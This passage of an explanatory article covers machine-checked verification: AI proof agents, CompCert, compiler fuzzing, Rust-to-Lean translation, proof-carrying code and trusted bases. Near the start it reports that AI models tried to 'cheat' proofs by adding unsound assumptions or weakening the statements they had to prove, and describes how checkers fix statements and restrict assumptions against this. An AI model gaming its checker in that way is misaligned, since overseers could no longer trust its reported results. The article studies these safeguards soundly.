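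AI systems make good proposers for the same reason. They are often good at searching, nobody can prove much about how they do it, and their developers replace them every few months. A proof about the checker survives each replacement. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built around an off-the-shelf language model that hands parts of a proof to copies of itself, more than 300 of them for the hardest proofs. As with any machine-checked proof, neither the model nor its copies have to be reliable, and the checker ignores an agent's own report of success. An article in ACM Queue proposes the same arrangement for actions, where an agent must prove that a plan is safe before carrying it out.

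However, an AI system may search for gaps in its checker, unlike a register allocator. Ho and colleagues found that models still tried to "cheat" by adding unsound assumptions or weakening what they had to prove. Ganguly and colleagues therefore fix the statement before the search starts and allow only assumptions from an approved list. The pattern also requires evidence that can be checked by a small program. A position in an array can be checked this way, but we have no comparable evidence for the claim that a summary of a book is fair.

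### CompCert

A proof about source code is of little use if the compiler translates the code wrongly. CompCert is a *certified compiler*, which means that its developers proved once, in Rocq, that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates. (A certifying compiler instead issues a new proof with each program.) According to Monniaux and Boulmé, if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program and that program runs without undefined behaviour, the theorem guarantees that the assembly code runs correctly and has the same observable behaviour as the source. Observable behaviour is how the program interacts with the outside world, so the compiler may rearrange the steps between those interactions.

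CompCert may refuse a program or stop with an internal error without violating the theorem. The theorem also does not cover undefined behaviour, of which the C standard lists 191 kinds, including reading outside an array. A certified compiler therefore preserves the behaviour of a correct program but does not repair a faulty one. For example, if the faulty binary search, written in C, gets a negative midpoint and reads a[mid], the theorem does not cover that run.

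The proof is feasible because CompCert works in a series of passes. Each pass either translates the program into an intermediate language a little closer to the machine or makes the code faster within the same language, and each has its own proof that the program's behaviour stays the same. If the passes from language A to B and from B to C both preserve behaviour, so does the whole translation from A to C. Someone who adds an optimization therefore has to prove only that the new pass preserves behaviour. Rocq rechecks the proof each time anyone builds the compiler from source, as *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) explains.

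This division into layers makes a change easier when the change stays within one layer. One of CompCert's developers compared two changes to the compiler in a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. Inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the called function, took some work to formalize, but it has few special cases, and a single general invariant was enough to prove it correct once and for all. Adding 64-bit integers to the compiler's 32-bit targets was "really painful" because it created new cases everywhere, from the definition of C down to the register allocator.

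### What random testing found

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen et al., 2011) reports an unusually direct test of whether such proofs help in practice. Its tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers, runs the results and compares a number summarizing the variables' final values. If one compiler's result differs from the majority's, that compiler is probably wrong. This only works if every program has exactly one correct result, so Csmith has to avoid all undefined behaviour and the 52 places where the C standard gives compilers a choice.

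In three years, the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler it tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true. Twenty-five of the GCC bugs received the highest priority, which blocks a release until they are fixed.

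Csmith found bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, but these were in parts without a proof. The study, as quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert had none of the bugs found in every other compiler's middle end, where most optimization happens. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

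The location of the bugs is more persuasive than their number. A low count could mean that CompCert's developers were careful or that it did fewer optimizations, but neither would explain why the wrong code came from the unproved parts. But the study's results don't extend to programs that use strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, because Csmith generated none of these.

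Later evidence mostly supports this. In *EMI Testing*, Su, Afshari and colleagues report more than 1,000 bugs over three years in GCC and LLVM, another widely used compiler. In 2014, a release of GCC mistranslated the Linux kernel. After CompCert gained 64-bit integers, further tests with Csmith found a number of missing cases, but in those cases the compiler stopped with an internal error instead of producing wrong code. Monniaux and Boulmé confirm that CompCert has had bugs that could silently produce wrong code. They trace the possible causes to what surrounds the proof, such as the formal descriptions of C and of the processor. The nuclear platform TELEPERM XS uses CompCert without its unproved extensions.

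It is less clear whether ordinary software needs this. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes a dispute in which one side considers every mistranslation a serious danger, even if it has caused no harm yet. The other side doubts that bugs found with random programs are worth fixing, since normal testing and heavy use probably reveal the serious ones anyway. That argument is reasonable when the compiler is mature and programs trigger its bugs only by accident. It is much weaker if someone deliberately writes code to trigger a bug, because heavy use by honest programmers doesn't reveal the cases an attacker would look for.

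### Proving code that already exists

CompCert's developers wrote it for proof from the beginning. Most software was written without a thought for proof, and its owners would like to keep it. One way to do so is to translate the existing program into the language of a proof assistant and prove theorems about the translation. The tools Charon and Aeneas do this for Rust. Charon extracts the program from inside the Rust compiler, and Aeneas turns it into pure functions in Lean. The faulty midpoint would look roughly like this:

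```
let s   ← lo + hi        (fails if the sum exceeds 2,147,483,647)
let mid ← s / 2
```

Each arrow marks a step that may fail. A proof that the program never fails has to show that every step succeeds, so it must explicitly rule out the overflow that Bentley missed.

Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust in this way, including SymCrypt's deployed implementations of SHA-3 and ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to withstand quantum computers. The Lean code ran to 237,160 lines, about 14 for each line of Rust. AI agents wrote most of the proofs, while people concentrated on the main theorems and on the 2,827 lines that restate the official standards and describe special processor instructions.

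The team could also apply some of the design choices after the code was written. When a function was too long to prove in one piece, a command split its Lean translation into smaller functions, leaving the Rust code unchanged, and proved that the result was equal to the original translation.

The work exposed a bug in SymCrypt's SHA-3 code, which returned some wrong bytes if a program requested output in several pieces and one of them started in the middle of an eight-byte word. The proof failed for that case, and the agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug by comparing implementations. The work also exposed a worse bug in code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM that SymCrypt does not distribute. A function should return 255 if two arrays are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracts 1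 and shifts the result right by 8 places instead of 16. If the combined number is 65,535, the wrong shift yields 255, so the function reports very different arrays as equal.

Translated programs are harder to verify than programs written for verification. EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, an established collection of small verified-programming problems. Ganguly and colleagues had an AI agent write ordinary Rust solutions to programming puzzles and translated 2,045 of them with Aeneas. From a sample of 2,000 statements about these programs, EasyProver proved 1,054, or 52.7%, with half an hour for each. Some of the rest were false, because the team had deliberately asked for false statements as well as true ones. But integer limits, array positions and the translated loops also require proofs that the mathematical version of a puzzle doesn't. The pipeline kept the programs relatively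 simple by excluding hash tables and anything that keeps state between calls.

Aeneas has similar gaps. It has limited support for *unsafe* Rust, in which programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks, and none for concurrent programs. The limited support for unsafe Rust matters because such code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software, according to a talk on the Lean website. Google engineers are working on a tool for unsafe Rust. The translation can also be wrong. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) mentions that the output of Hax, another translator, differs from Rust's real behaviour for certain patterns of code. To guard against such errors, Ganguly and colleagues run the original and translated programs on the same inputs and keep a program only if all the results agree.

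### Changing the language or keeping the code

Chlipala would rather change the languages than keep adapting proofs to old code. In *rewrite all the code all the time*, he argues that code will become disposable, much as assembly code is today, and that organizations will keep specifications and regenerate everything else from them. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, a company would add a requirement and rebuild all its software. He rejects English as the source language because it is ambiguous, and a code generator can misread it through honest misunderstanding or malice.

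He also doubts that existing code is as permanent as it looks. When he began graduate school, "everyone" agreed that serious programming tools had to work with programs for x86 processors. Then phones and web applications brought new processors and languages, and developers wrote the software for them almost from scratch within a few years.

Some practical evidence supports languages designed with proof in mind. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) had an AI agent repair a seven-year-old SPARK proof that the latest version of the prover no longer accepted. The agent took about an hour to do what he had expected to take several days. He credits the language, in which the program text also contains the specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof. This is a single case, and Ochem works for the company that sells SPARK tools. Programs written in such languages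 can also be fast. In the comparison by Ho and colleagues, the fastest verified version of ML-KEM was written in Jasmin, a language built for verified cryptography.

The first objections to Chlipala's position concern the people who write and review software. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write proofs about large systems, and he notes that for most software, bugs have cost less than proofs would. *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) points out that people who want to review AI-written code have good reason to choose a language they already know. Ho and colleagues report that product engineers distrust code generated by verification tools because they fear they won't be able to maintain it. SymCrypt's Rust code also has to work with existing C code and share its data structures, and some older platforms have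 no Rust compiler.

AI systems weaken the argument that there are too few experts, since agents now write most of the proofs in a project like SymCrypt. They do less to answer Galois's objection that most software has no coherent specification from which to regenerate it. For much old software, the program is the only complete record of what it should do.

Microsoft ported SymCrypt's SHA-3 and ML-KEM from C to Rust, and only then could the proofs in Aeneas leave out pointers and overlapping memory. SymCrypt is often described as proof that engineers can keep their code, but I think it partly supports Chlipala, because changing the language made the proofs much easier. However, many programmers already use Rust, Microsoft made the change one algorithm at a time, and most of the library is still in C and assembly.

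## Proof-carrying code

The SymCrypt proofs are about Rust source code. Someone who receives only the compiled library cannot check them and must trust that Microsoft compiled the code it verified. Proof-carrying code avoids this by attaching a proof to the machine code. George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University designed it for operating system kernels that run small programs supplied by users. These programs run fast inside the kernel, but a faulty one could overwrite any user's data.

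Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, call the party that runs the program the *code consumer* and the party that supplies it the *code producer*. The scheme has five steps:

1. The consumer publishes a *safety policy*, the rules that every supplied program must provably obey.
2. The producer computes a verification condition from the program's machine code and proves it.
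3. The producer sends the machine code and the proof in one file.
4. The consumer recomputes the verification condition from the code it received and checks that the proof proves exactly this formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further checks.

The consumer has to compute the formula itself, because a producer who supplied both the formula and the proof could send a valid proof of something unrelated to the code's safety, such as 1 = 1.

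### A policy for two words of memory

Necula and Lee illustrate the scheme with a kernel that keeps a table containing one entry per user process. Each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag followed by a data word. A user's program may read both words of its own entry, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. The kernel starts the program with the entry's address in register r0. If r0 is 1000, the tag is at address 1000 and the data word is at 1008.

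The kernel states these permissions as a precondition, given here in simplified notation:

```
0 ≤ r0 < 2^64
readable(r0)
readable(r0 + 8)
mem[r0] ≠ 0  ⇒  writable(r0 + 8)
```

Here mem[a] is the content of memory at address a, and ⇒ means "implies". The precondition doesn't mention any other address, so nobody can prove that a program may access one. A policy can also include a postcondition, for example that the program has released a lock before it returns. The policy here needs none, so its postcondition is "true".

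The rest of the policy consists of the rules of inference that a proof may use and the procedure for computing verification conditions. To justify that procedure, Necula and Lee described an imaginary processor that tests readable(a) before every load from address a and writable(a) before every store to it, and gets stuck if a test fails. They proved that a program whose verification condition is provable never gets stuck on this processor. A real processor doesn't perform these tests, but it runs such a program the same way because none of the tests could fail.

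### From machine code to a formula

The following program adds 1 to the data word if the tag permits it. It has seven instructions, written here in a more readable form than the original assembly language:

```
1   r1 := r0 + 8            address of the data word
2   r0 := mem[r0 + 8]       the data word
3   r2 := mem[r1 − 8]       the tag
4   r0 := r0 + 1
5   if r2 = 0 go to 7       skip the write if the tag is 0
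6   mem[r1] := r0           write the data word back
7   return
```

Necula and Lee deliberately made the program awkward. It loads the data and adds 1 before checking the tag. It also overwrites r0, which held the address of the entry, and reaches the tag by going forward 8 bytes and back again. Optimizing compilers produce code like this because it suits the processor.

The verification condition comes from working backwards through the program, as with Hoare's rule for assignments. Each kind of instruction has its own rule, in which "Next" stands for the condition of the instruction that follows:

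```
r := s + n             Next, with s + n in place of r
r := mem[a]            readable(a)  ∧  Next, with mem[a] in place of r
mem[a] := r            writable(a)  ∧  Next, with the updated memory in place of mem
if r = 0 go to L       (r = 0 ⇒ condition at L)  ∧  (r ≠ 0 ⇒ Next)
return                 the postcondition
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". A load adds the requirement that its address be readable, and a store adds the requirement that its address be writable. A branch requires whatever the chosen path requires, but only in the case where the program takes that path. For the seven instructions, this gives:

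| Before instruction | Condition |
|---|---|
| 7 | true |
| 6 | writable(r1) |
| 5 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 4 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1) |
| 3 | readable(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 2 | readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r1 − 8) ∧ (mem[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r1)) |
| 1 | readable(r0 + 8) ∧ readable(r0 + 8 − 8) ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8)) |

The producer has to prove that the precondition implies the last line, for every value of r0 and every content of memory:

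```
for all r0, mem:   precondition  ⇒  readable(r0 + 8)
                                    ∧ readable(r0 + 8 − 8)
                                    ∧ (mem[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))
```

In words, if the kernel's guarantees hold, then the data word is readable, the tag is readable, and the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. Each of these conclusions is one of the guarantees once r0 + 8 − 8 is replaced by r0. That replacement needs its own rule because the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. Adding 8 and then subtracting it returns the original number only if that number was a valid register value, so the precondition includes 0 ≤ r0 < 2⁶⁴.

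A simple theorem prover found this proof automatically, and the consumer's checker validated it in 1.4 milliseconds. The checker was about five pages of C, and programmers who distrusted it could write their own. Necula and Lee wrote proofs in a notation called LF, in which checking a proof is a form of type checking, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a name.

### Tampering

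Suppose an attacker intercepts the file and deletes instruction 5, so that the program always writes. The consumer recomputes the condition and gets writable(r0 + 8) without the part about the tag. The attached proof doesn't prove this, and the attacker can't write a new one, because the precondition doesn't guarantee that r0 + 8 is writable when the tag is zero. Changing the proof instead of the code doesn't help either. The checker rejects the altered proof if it contains an invalid step or proves a different formula. If it is still a valid proof of the right formula, the program is as safe as before.

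Suppose the attacker changes instruction 4 so that it adds 2 instead of 1. The condition before instruction 4 doesn't mention r0, so the verification condition stays the same and the old proof is still valid. The kernel accepts the altered program, which then writes wrong data. Necula and Lee call the scheme "completely tamper-proof", since any alteration is "either detected or harmless", but "harmless" means only that the program still obeys the policy. If the policy required the data word to increase by exactly 1, the kernel would reject the altered program.

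### Packet filters

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on *packet filters*, small programs that examine each packet arriving from the network and decide whether an application wants it. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, but write only to the scratch area. All jumps had to go forwards, so every filter was certain to finish. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language:

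| Filter accepts | Instructions | File size (bytes) | Validation (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

They then ran equivalent filters built in other ways on 200,000 packets recorded at their university. The Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), the standard method at the time, interprets a filter written in a restricted language and checks each memory access as it happens. It was about ten times slower than the proved filters. The proved filters also ran about 25% faster than filters protected by *software fault isolation*, which inserts checks into the machine code before memory accesses. Filters written in the safe part of the language Modula-3 were slower too, partly because there was no way to tell the compiler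 that a packet is at least 64 bytes long, so it kept checks that the proofs showed to be unnecessary.

A proof-carrying packet filter is validated only once, and it gradually makes up the time this takes by processing packets faster. The TCP filter needed 1,200 packets to do so compared with BPF, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took less than half a minute.

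The comparison with fault isolation is the most informative, because both versions used the same hand-written assembly code and differed mainly in the inserted checks. It slightly favoured fault isolation, because it let those filters read the whole 2,048-byte block containing a packet. The tenfold advantage over BPF mostly reflects the overhead of interpretation, which a compiler could also have removed, as Necula and Lee acknowledge. The saving per packet was also small, at about 0.06 microseconds, since it took 28,000 packets to recover 1.71 milliseconds.

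The filters had no loops, which made them much easier to prove safe. Necula and Lee called their prover "a toy". It usually needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, but sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a simple fact, for example that a number greater than 0 is also at least 0. They also proved the safety of a checksum routine with a loop, but had to write the loop's invariants by hand. The routine ran twice as fast as the version in the operating system's kernel. They considered finding such invariants the main obstacle to automatic proofs for machine code.

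Branches can also make the formula very large. Under the branch rule, the condition for the code after a branch can appear twice, once for each path. With 20 branches in a row, the condition for the code after the last one could appear 2²⁰ times, about a million. An invariant between the branches prevents this by splitting the program into pieces that are proved separately. The filters were too short for the problem to arise.

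### Compilers that write the proofs

A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applied the scheme to a loop that adds up a list of integers and pairs of integers. The function was hand-written in assembly language for Standard ML programs to call, and the policy required it to respect the ML compiler's memory layout for data. The loop's invariant was only that one register points to a list and another holds an integer. Necula observed that invariants for policies of this kind generally just list the types of the values in the registers. A compiler already has these types, so it can generate the invariants.

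*The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes Touchstone, a certifying compiler for a safe subset of C. Touchstone translated a program into optimized machine code, added the invariants and passed the result to a prover. The difficult part was removing array checks. In a safe language, every access to a[i] first tests that i lies within the array. If a loop starts at i = 0, only increases i and runs only while i is less than the array's length, the test can never fail and the compiler can drop it. The prover then had to show that the access was safe without the test. It usually could, because the compiler dropped a test only when it had itself proved that the test was unnecessary.

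On eight test programs, the machine code ran on average about 10% faster than the output of the GNU C compiler and about 12% slower than that of the computer manufacturer's compiler. Neither of those compilers' outputs included array checks. Proofs averaged 2.5 times the size of the machine code. Computing the verification conditions and checking the proofs, the only parts a consumer has to run, took 6% of the total time for compiling and certifying. To get these results, Necula and Lee added one-line preconditions to three programs, and two others kept some of their array checks. Their compiler did not yet support floating-point numbers, function pointers or recursive data structures.

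Touchstone is a certifying compiler, which produces a proof for each program it compiles, whereas CompCert is a certified compiler, with a single proof that covers all programs. In *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, Chlipala compares a certified compiler to a building firm that has passed an extensive examination and only builds good houses, and a certifying compiler to a firm that delivers each house with documents that let an expert quickly confirm it is sound.

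CompCert's theorem is much stronger, because Touchstone proved only that the machine code used memory and types correctly. If a bug made Touchstone subtract array elements instead of adding them, the proof would still succeed. In practice, Necula and Lee caught many compiler errors through the proofs and encountered only one that the proofs missed.

CompCert's theorem is not enough, however, for someone who receives machine code from a stranger. The code carries no evidence of where it came from, so the recipient can't tell whether CompCert produced it or somebody edited it afterwards without obtaining the source code and compiling it again. With a certifying compiler, the recipient need not trust the compiler or even know which one the producer used, and the compiler's developers can add an optimization without proving anything about it. Chlipala uses "certifying compiler" more broadly,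 for compilers that translate a program together with whatever proof it already has. Such a compiler could also translate a proof of functional correctness into one about the machine code.

### Types in place of proofs

A separate proof takes up space, and producing it requires a theorem prover. *Typed assembly language*, which Greg Morrisett and others developed in the late 1990s, avoids both by putting the evidence into the program as types. Each point to which the program can jump has a list of what the registers must contain on arrival:

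```
loop:   r1 is an integer,  r2 points to a pair of integers
    r3 := mem[r2]          accepted: r3 is now an integer
    r1 := r1 + r3          accepted: r1 is still an integer
    r4 := mem[r1]          rejected: r1 is not a pointer
```

A checker reads the instructions in order, updating the list after each one. At each jump, it compares the current list with the one at the destination. These lists serve as the loop invariants, and the checker needs no theorem prover. The original design's weakness was arithmetic. Necula and Lee pointed out in 1998 that it could not confirm that a program was still safe after a compiler had removed array checks. *Type-Preserving Compilation for Large-Scale Optimizing Object-Oriented Compilers* (Condit, Chen and colleagues, 2008) showed that a large optimizing compiler could preserve types through to its output.

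### A smaller trusted base

In these systems, the consumer has to trust the procedure that computes verification conditions and the rules about types, as well as a small proof checker. In a commercial version for Java, the procedure had grown to 23,000 lines of C, according to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001). Suppose a mistake in it left out the requirement writable(a) for one rarely used store instruction. A hostile program could then use that instruction to write anywhere, and its verification condition would be easy to prove. Even a correct proof checker would accept the proof, because it would be a valid proof of the wrong formula. The Java version also had about 150 rules about types, according to Necula's textbook chapter *Proof-Carrying Code*.

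Appel removed the procedure altogether. His system describes in logic what each processor instruction does to the registers and memory. An instruction that would break the policy has no next state. The producer directly proves that the program is safe, meaning that every state it can reach has a next state. The proof can still use the rules for loads, stores and branches, but the producer must prove them too, so the consumer doesn't have to trust them. A producer can also invent a new type system and send a proof that it is sound.

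*A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes a system for a large part of the Sparc instruction set in which the consumer has to trust only 2,668 lines. Of these, 803 are the checker, written in C, and 1,465 describe the processor. Most of the rest are the basic rules of logic and arithmetic. The earlier commercial system had 36,000 lines in total, and Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. Leaving instructions out of the processor description is safe because the policy treats any missing instruction as illegal.

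This makes more work for the producer, because the proof has to build up everything from basic logic, including what it means for a register to hold a pointer to a list. Appel's first model of types could not handle records whose fields change while the program runs. In his chapter, Necula concedes that the older design's checker is less trustworthy, but he defends the design because it requires less of the producer and had worked on very large programs.

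### Proof size and checking time

Much of a formal proof is repetition that a more capable checker could reconstruct. In Necula and Rahul's *oracle-based checking*, the checker itself searches for the proof, and the producer sends only hints about which rule to use when several might apply. If four rules could apply, two bits identify the right one. For Java programs compiled to assembly language, the hints averaged 12% of the size of the code, about a thirtieth of the size of earlier proofs. A wrong hint can only make the search fail, so the consumer doesn't have to trust the hints.

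The drawback is a more complicated checker. Appel and colleagues instead accepted larger proofs to keep their checker simple. They stored each repeated part only once so that the proofs would not grow exponentially. Checking a sample proof made up of many lemmas about Sparc programs took about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer, far longer than the packet filters had needed.

*Abstraction-Carrying Code*, by Albert, Puebla and Hermenegildo, replaces proofs with the results of *static analysis*, which runs a program on descriptions of values instead of actual values. Suppose x starts at 0 and a loop keeps adding 2. An analyser might begin with "x is 0", find after one round that this is too narrow, and settle on "x is even". Finding a description that no longer changes can take many rounds. The consumer receives the final description and needs only one pass to confirm it, since 0 is even and an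 even number plus 2 is even. The policies can cover more than memory. One example allows a program to open files only in the temporary-files directory, and the system checks this by describing the possible file names.

### Load-time checks in use today

The most widely used relative of proof-carrying code is the Java bytecode verifier. Java compilers translate programs into bytecode, an intermediate language whose instructions indicate the types of their operands, and the virtual machine checks these types when it loads the program. Necula's chapter treats this verifier, the similar one in Microsoft's .NET platform, and typed assembly language as special cases of proof-carrying code in which type declarations replace the proof. A version of the Java verifier for small devices also required the file to include loop invariants, to make checking simpler and faster.

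WebAssembly, a compact code format that web browsers run, works in a similar way. The browser checks a module's types before running it and keeps every memory access inside the module's own memory. The Linux kernel accepts small programs in a format called eBPF, a descendant of the packet filter that Necula and Lee measured. The kernel's verifier follows the possible paths through a program, tracks which values each register could hold, and rejects any program it cannot show to be safe.

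In all three cases, the policy is largely built into the verifier, and the producer can't supply an argument that the verifier wasn't built to check. Two of Touchstone's test programs used array positions that they had stored in another table. These positions were always valid, but showing this required reasoning about the whole program. A Java virtual machine has to test such positions while the program runs, and the eBPF verifier would reject the program unless it contained a test. A general proof could include the reason the positions are valid and make the test unnecessary. However, producers don't need to know any logic to use these platforms.

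### Signatures and sandboxes

The usual protections against untrusted code are digital signatures, which confirm who supplied a program and that nobody has changed it since, and *sandboxes*, which restrict a program while it runs. The tag program shows how their guarantees differ from that of a proof:

| | Signature | Sandbox | Attached proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own program writes when the tag is 0 | accepts it | stops the write, if it enforces the tag rule | rejects the program |
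| An attacker makes it add 2 instead of 1 | rejects it | runs it | accepts it |
| Work for the supplier | signing | none | finding a proof |
| Cost while the program runs | none | checks or other overhead | none |

Necula's objection to signatures was that even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. Chlipala gives the example of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package whose new maintainer hid a vulnerability in it that appeared only in circumstances involving bitcoin. The package came from its maintainer, so checking its origin would not have helped. But most early work on proof-carrying code dealt with memory safety, which JavaScript already provides, so such a proof would not have helped either. Stopping the attack would have required a policy about what the package may do with other people's money or data, and its users would have had to write it before they knew about the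 attack.

A sandbox can enforce a limit on any program without the supplier's cooperation. But when a program crosses the limit, the sandbox can often only stop it, possibly in the middle of an important task. Chlipala also notes that sandboxes can't establish that a program returns the right results, and typically don't prevent leaks through timing. A proof can cover both correct results and timing leaks, but only if the policy includes them, and the policy for the tag program includes neither.

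These methods can also support each other. Necula and Lee proved that their filters with inserted checks were safe, so the kernel didn't have to trust the tool that inserted the checks. A consumer can require a signature as well as a proof, and the signature check would have detected the attacker's change from 1 to 2.

### Why the general scheme stayed rare

Necula and Lee's 1996 paper won the best paper award at its conference, and the later systems showed that the scheme could handle real compilers and large programs. But general proofs of safety never became a normal part of software distribution. The original papers had already identified producing the proofs as the main difficulty. Albert and colleagues wrote that practical use depended on expressive policies, automatic generation of certificates and fast checking.

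Proofs could be checked quickly, but they were hardest to generate automatically for the policies where they were most useful. Compilers could generate proofs automatically for policies about types and memory, because compilation already produced most of the argument. For those same policies, however, a Java-style verifier gave code consumers much of the protection without a general proof. The proofs mainly added speed, by removing run-time checks, and a smaller trusted base. They offered far more for policies such as the tag rule, which Java's types can't express. But the more a policy departed from the types a compiler knew, the more people had to write invariants and guide provers by hand.

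The producer also had to do the extra work, even though the consumer got the protection. A company with a good reputation could sign its programs instead, and Necula and Lee themselves expected signatures to be faster to check and much faster to produce than proofs. Producers could supply proofs only to consumers who had published a policy, and few consumers had reason to write one while nobody was sending them proofs.

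The SymCrypt project showed that AI agents can now do much of the work that Necula and Lee's prover could not do unaided. Proofs for richer policies are therefore much more realistic than they were in 1996, provided that somebody writes the policies.

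## What must be trusted without proof

The 2,668 lines that a code consumer has to trust in the system by Appel and colleagues don't include the compiler that translated the checker, the operating system or the processor itself. Every machine-checked proof has a *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that the proof itself doesn't cover. For a withdrawal program with a proof that the balance never goes below zero, it has seven layers:

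| Layer | What can happen if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Axioms | A contradiction among them makes every statement provable, including false ones |
| Kernel | It accepts a file that is not a proof |
| Link between specification and code | The theorem is true, but about a different program from the one that runs |
| Compiler | The machine code subtracts the wrong amount, although the source code is correct |
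| Run-time library | A routine that the program calls, for example to reserve memory, overwrites the balance |
| Operating system | Another program changes the balance in memory |
| Hardware | The processor miscalculates, or a memory cell changes its value |

Bad axioms or a faulty kernel can make the theorem false. A fault in any other layer leaves the theorem true, but the running program may violate it. The kernel is also a program, so a fault in any of the last four layers (its compiler, library, operating system or processor) can make it accept a false theorem even if its source code is perfect.

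### Axioms, definitions and compiled code

Contradictory axioms can be used to prove any program correct, even a faulty one. Suppose the axioms prove both A and not-A. From A it follows that "A or the program is correct". Since not-A rules out the first half, the program is correct. The same argument proves any other statement, so people show that a checker is broken by getting it to accept a proof of *False*, a statement that is false by definition.

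How much we must trust the axioms depends on the theorem. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a proof of safety needs only axioms that don't contradict each other. If the claim "no run ever produces a negative balance" were false, some run would reach a negative balance after finitely many steps, and writing out those steps would disprove the claim. Axioms that also proved the claim would therefore be contradictory. Freedom from contradiction isn't enough for the claim "this program always finishes." No finite record of a run shows that it will go on forever, so axioms that don't contradict each other could still prove a false claim of this kind.

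Authors can also add their own axioms, which Lean lists on request. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a proof about finite fields, assumes two results from the literature. It also runs 25 checking programs outside the kernel for its largest calculations, so readers have to trust Lean's compiler and interpreter. *count-catcher* (2026), a tool for proving how many solutions a logical formula has, also requires trust in fast versions of library functions that nobody has proved equal to the originals.

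A mismatch between a function's logical definition and its compiled code let the security firm Trail of Bits "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines of Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that, for certain extreme inputs, one of Lean's text-handling functions returned an empty string by its logical definition but the whole text when compiled. Together, the two results gave a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on the compiler. In a verified program, the same mismatch would make the program behave differently from what was proved about it, and no list of axioms would reveal the problem.

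Definitions need as much care as axioms. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) gives the example of a proof assistant that defines "multiplication" as some other operation. The kernel would check every step correctly, but a theorem using that definition would not mean what its readers think. Translators such as Aeneas must also be trusted, because the SymCrypt proofs are about a Lean translation of the Rust code.

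The lower layers can fail through deliberate attack as well as by accident. In 1984, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that inserts a back door into certain programs and into any new version of itself, so that reading source code does not reveal it. In a hardware attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory rows so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. A proof about the withdrawal program assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there.

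### Bugs in verified systems

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which keep shared data consistent across several computers. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The proofs had relied on false assumptions about the systems' surroundings, mostly where verified code met unverified code. The team then built a tool to test these boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

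In a similar case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with a Claude agent. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't see that the code was verified and give up. The agent used *fuzzers*, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. Sixteen of them ran lean-zip about 106 million times in roughly 19 hours.

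They found no memory errors in the proved code but found one in Lean's run-time library. To reserve memory for an array, the library added 24 bytes of bookkeeping to the requested length. For lengths near 2⁶⁴, the sum wrapped around to a small number, much as in the faulty binary search. The library then reserved only a few bytes, and the program could read far more data into them than they could hold. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug, so it affected other Lean programs too, regardless of what had been proved about them.

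The fuzzers also found a denial-of-service flaw in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. A 156-byte file could have a stated uncompressed size of several billion gigabytes, and lean-zip would try to reserve that much memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. The agents had proved nothing about lean-zip's archive-reading code. The theorem about compressing and decompressing couldn't have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send anything.

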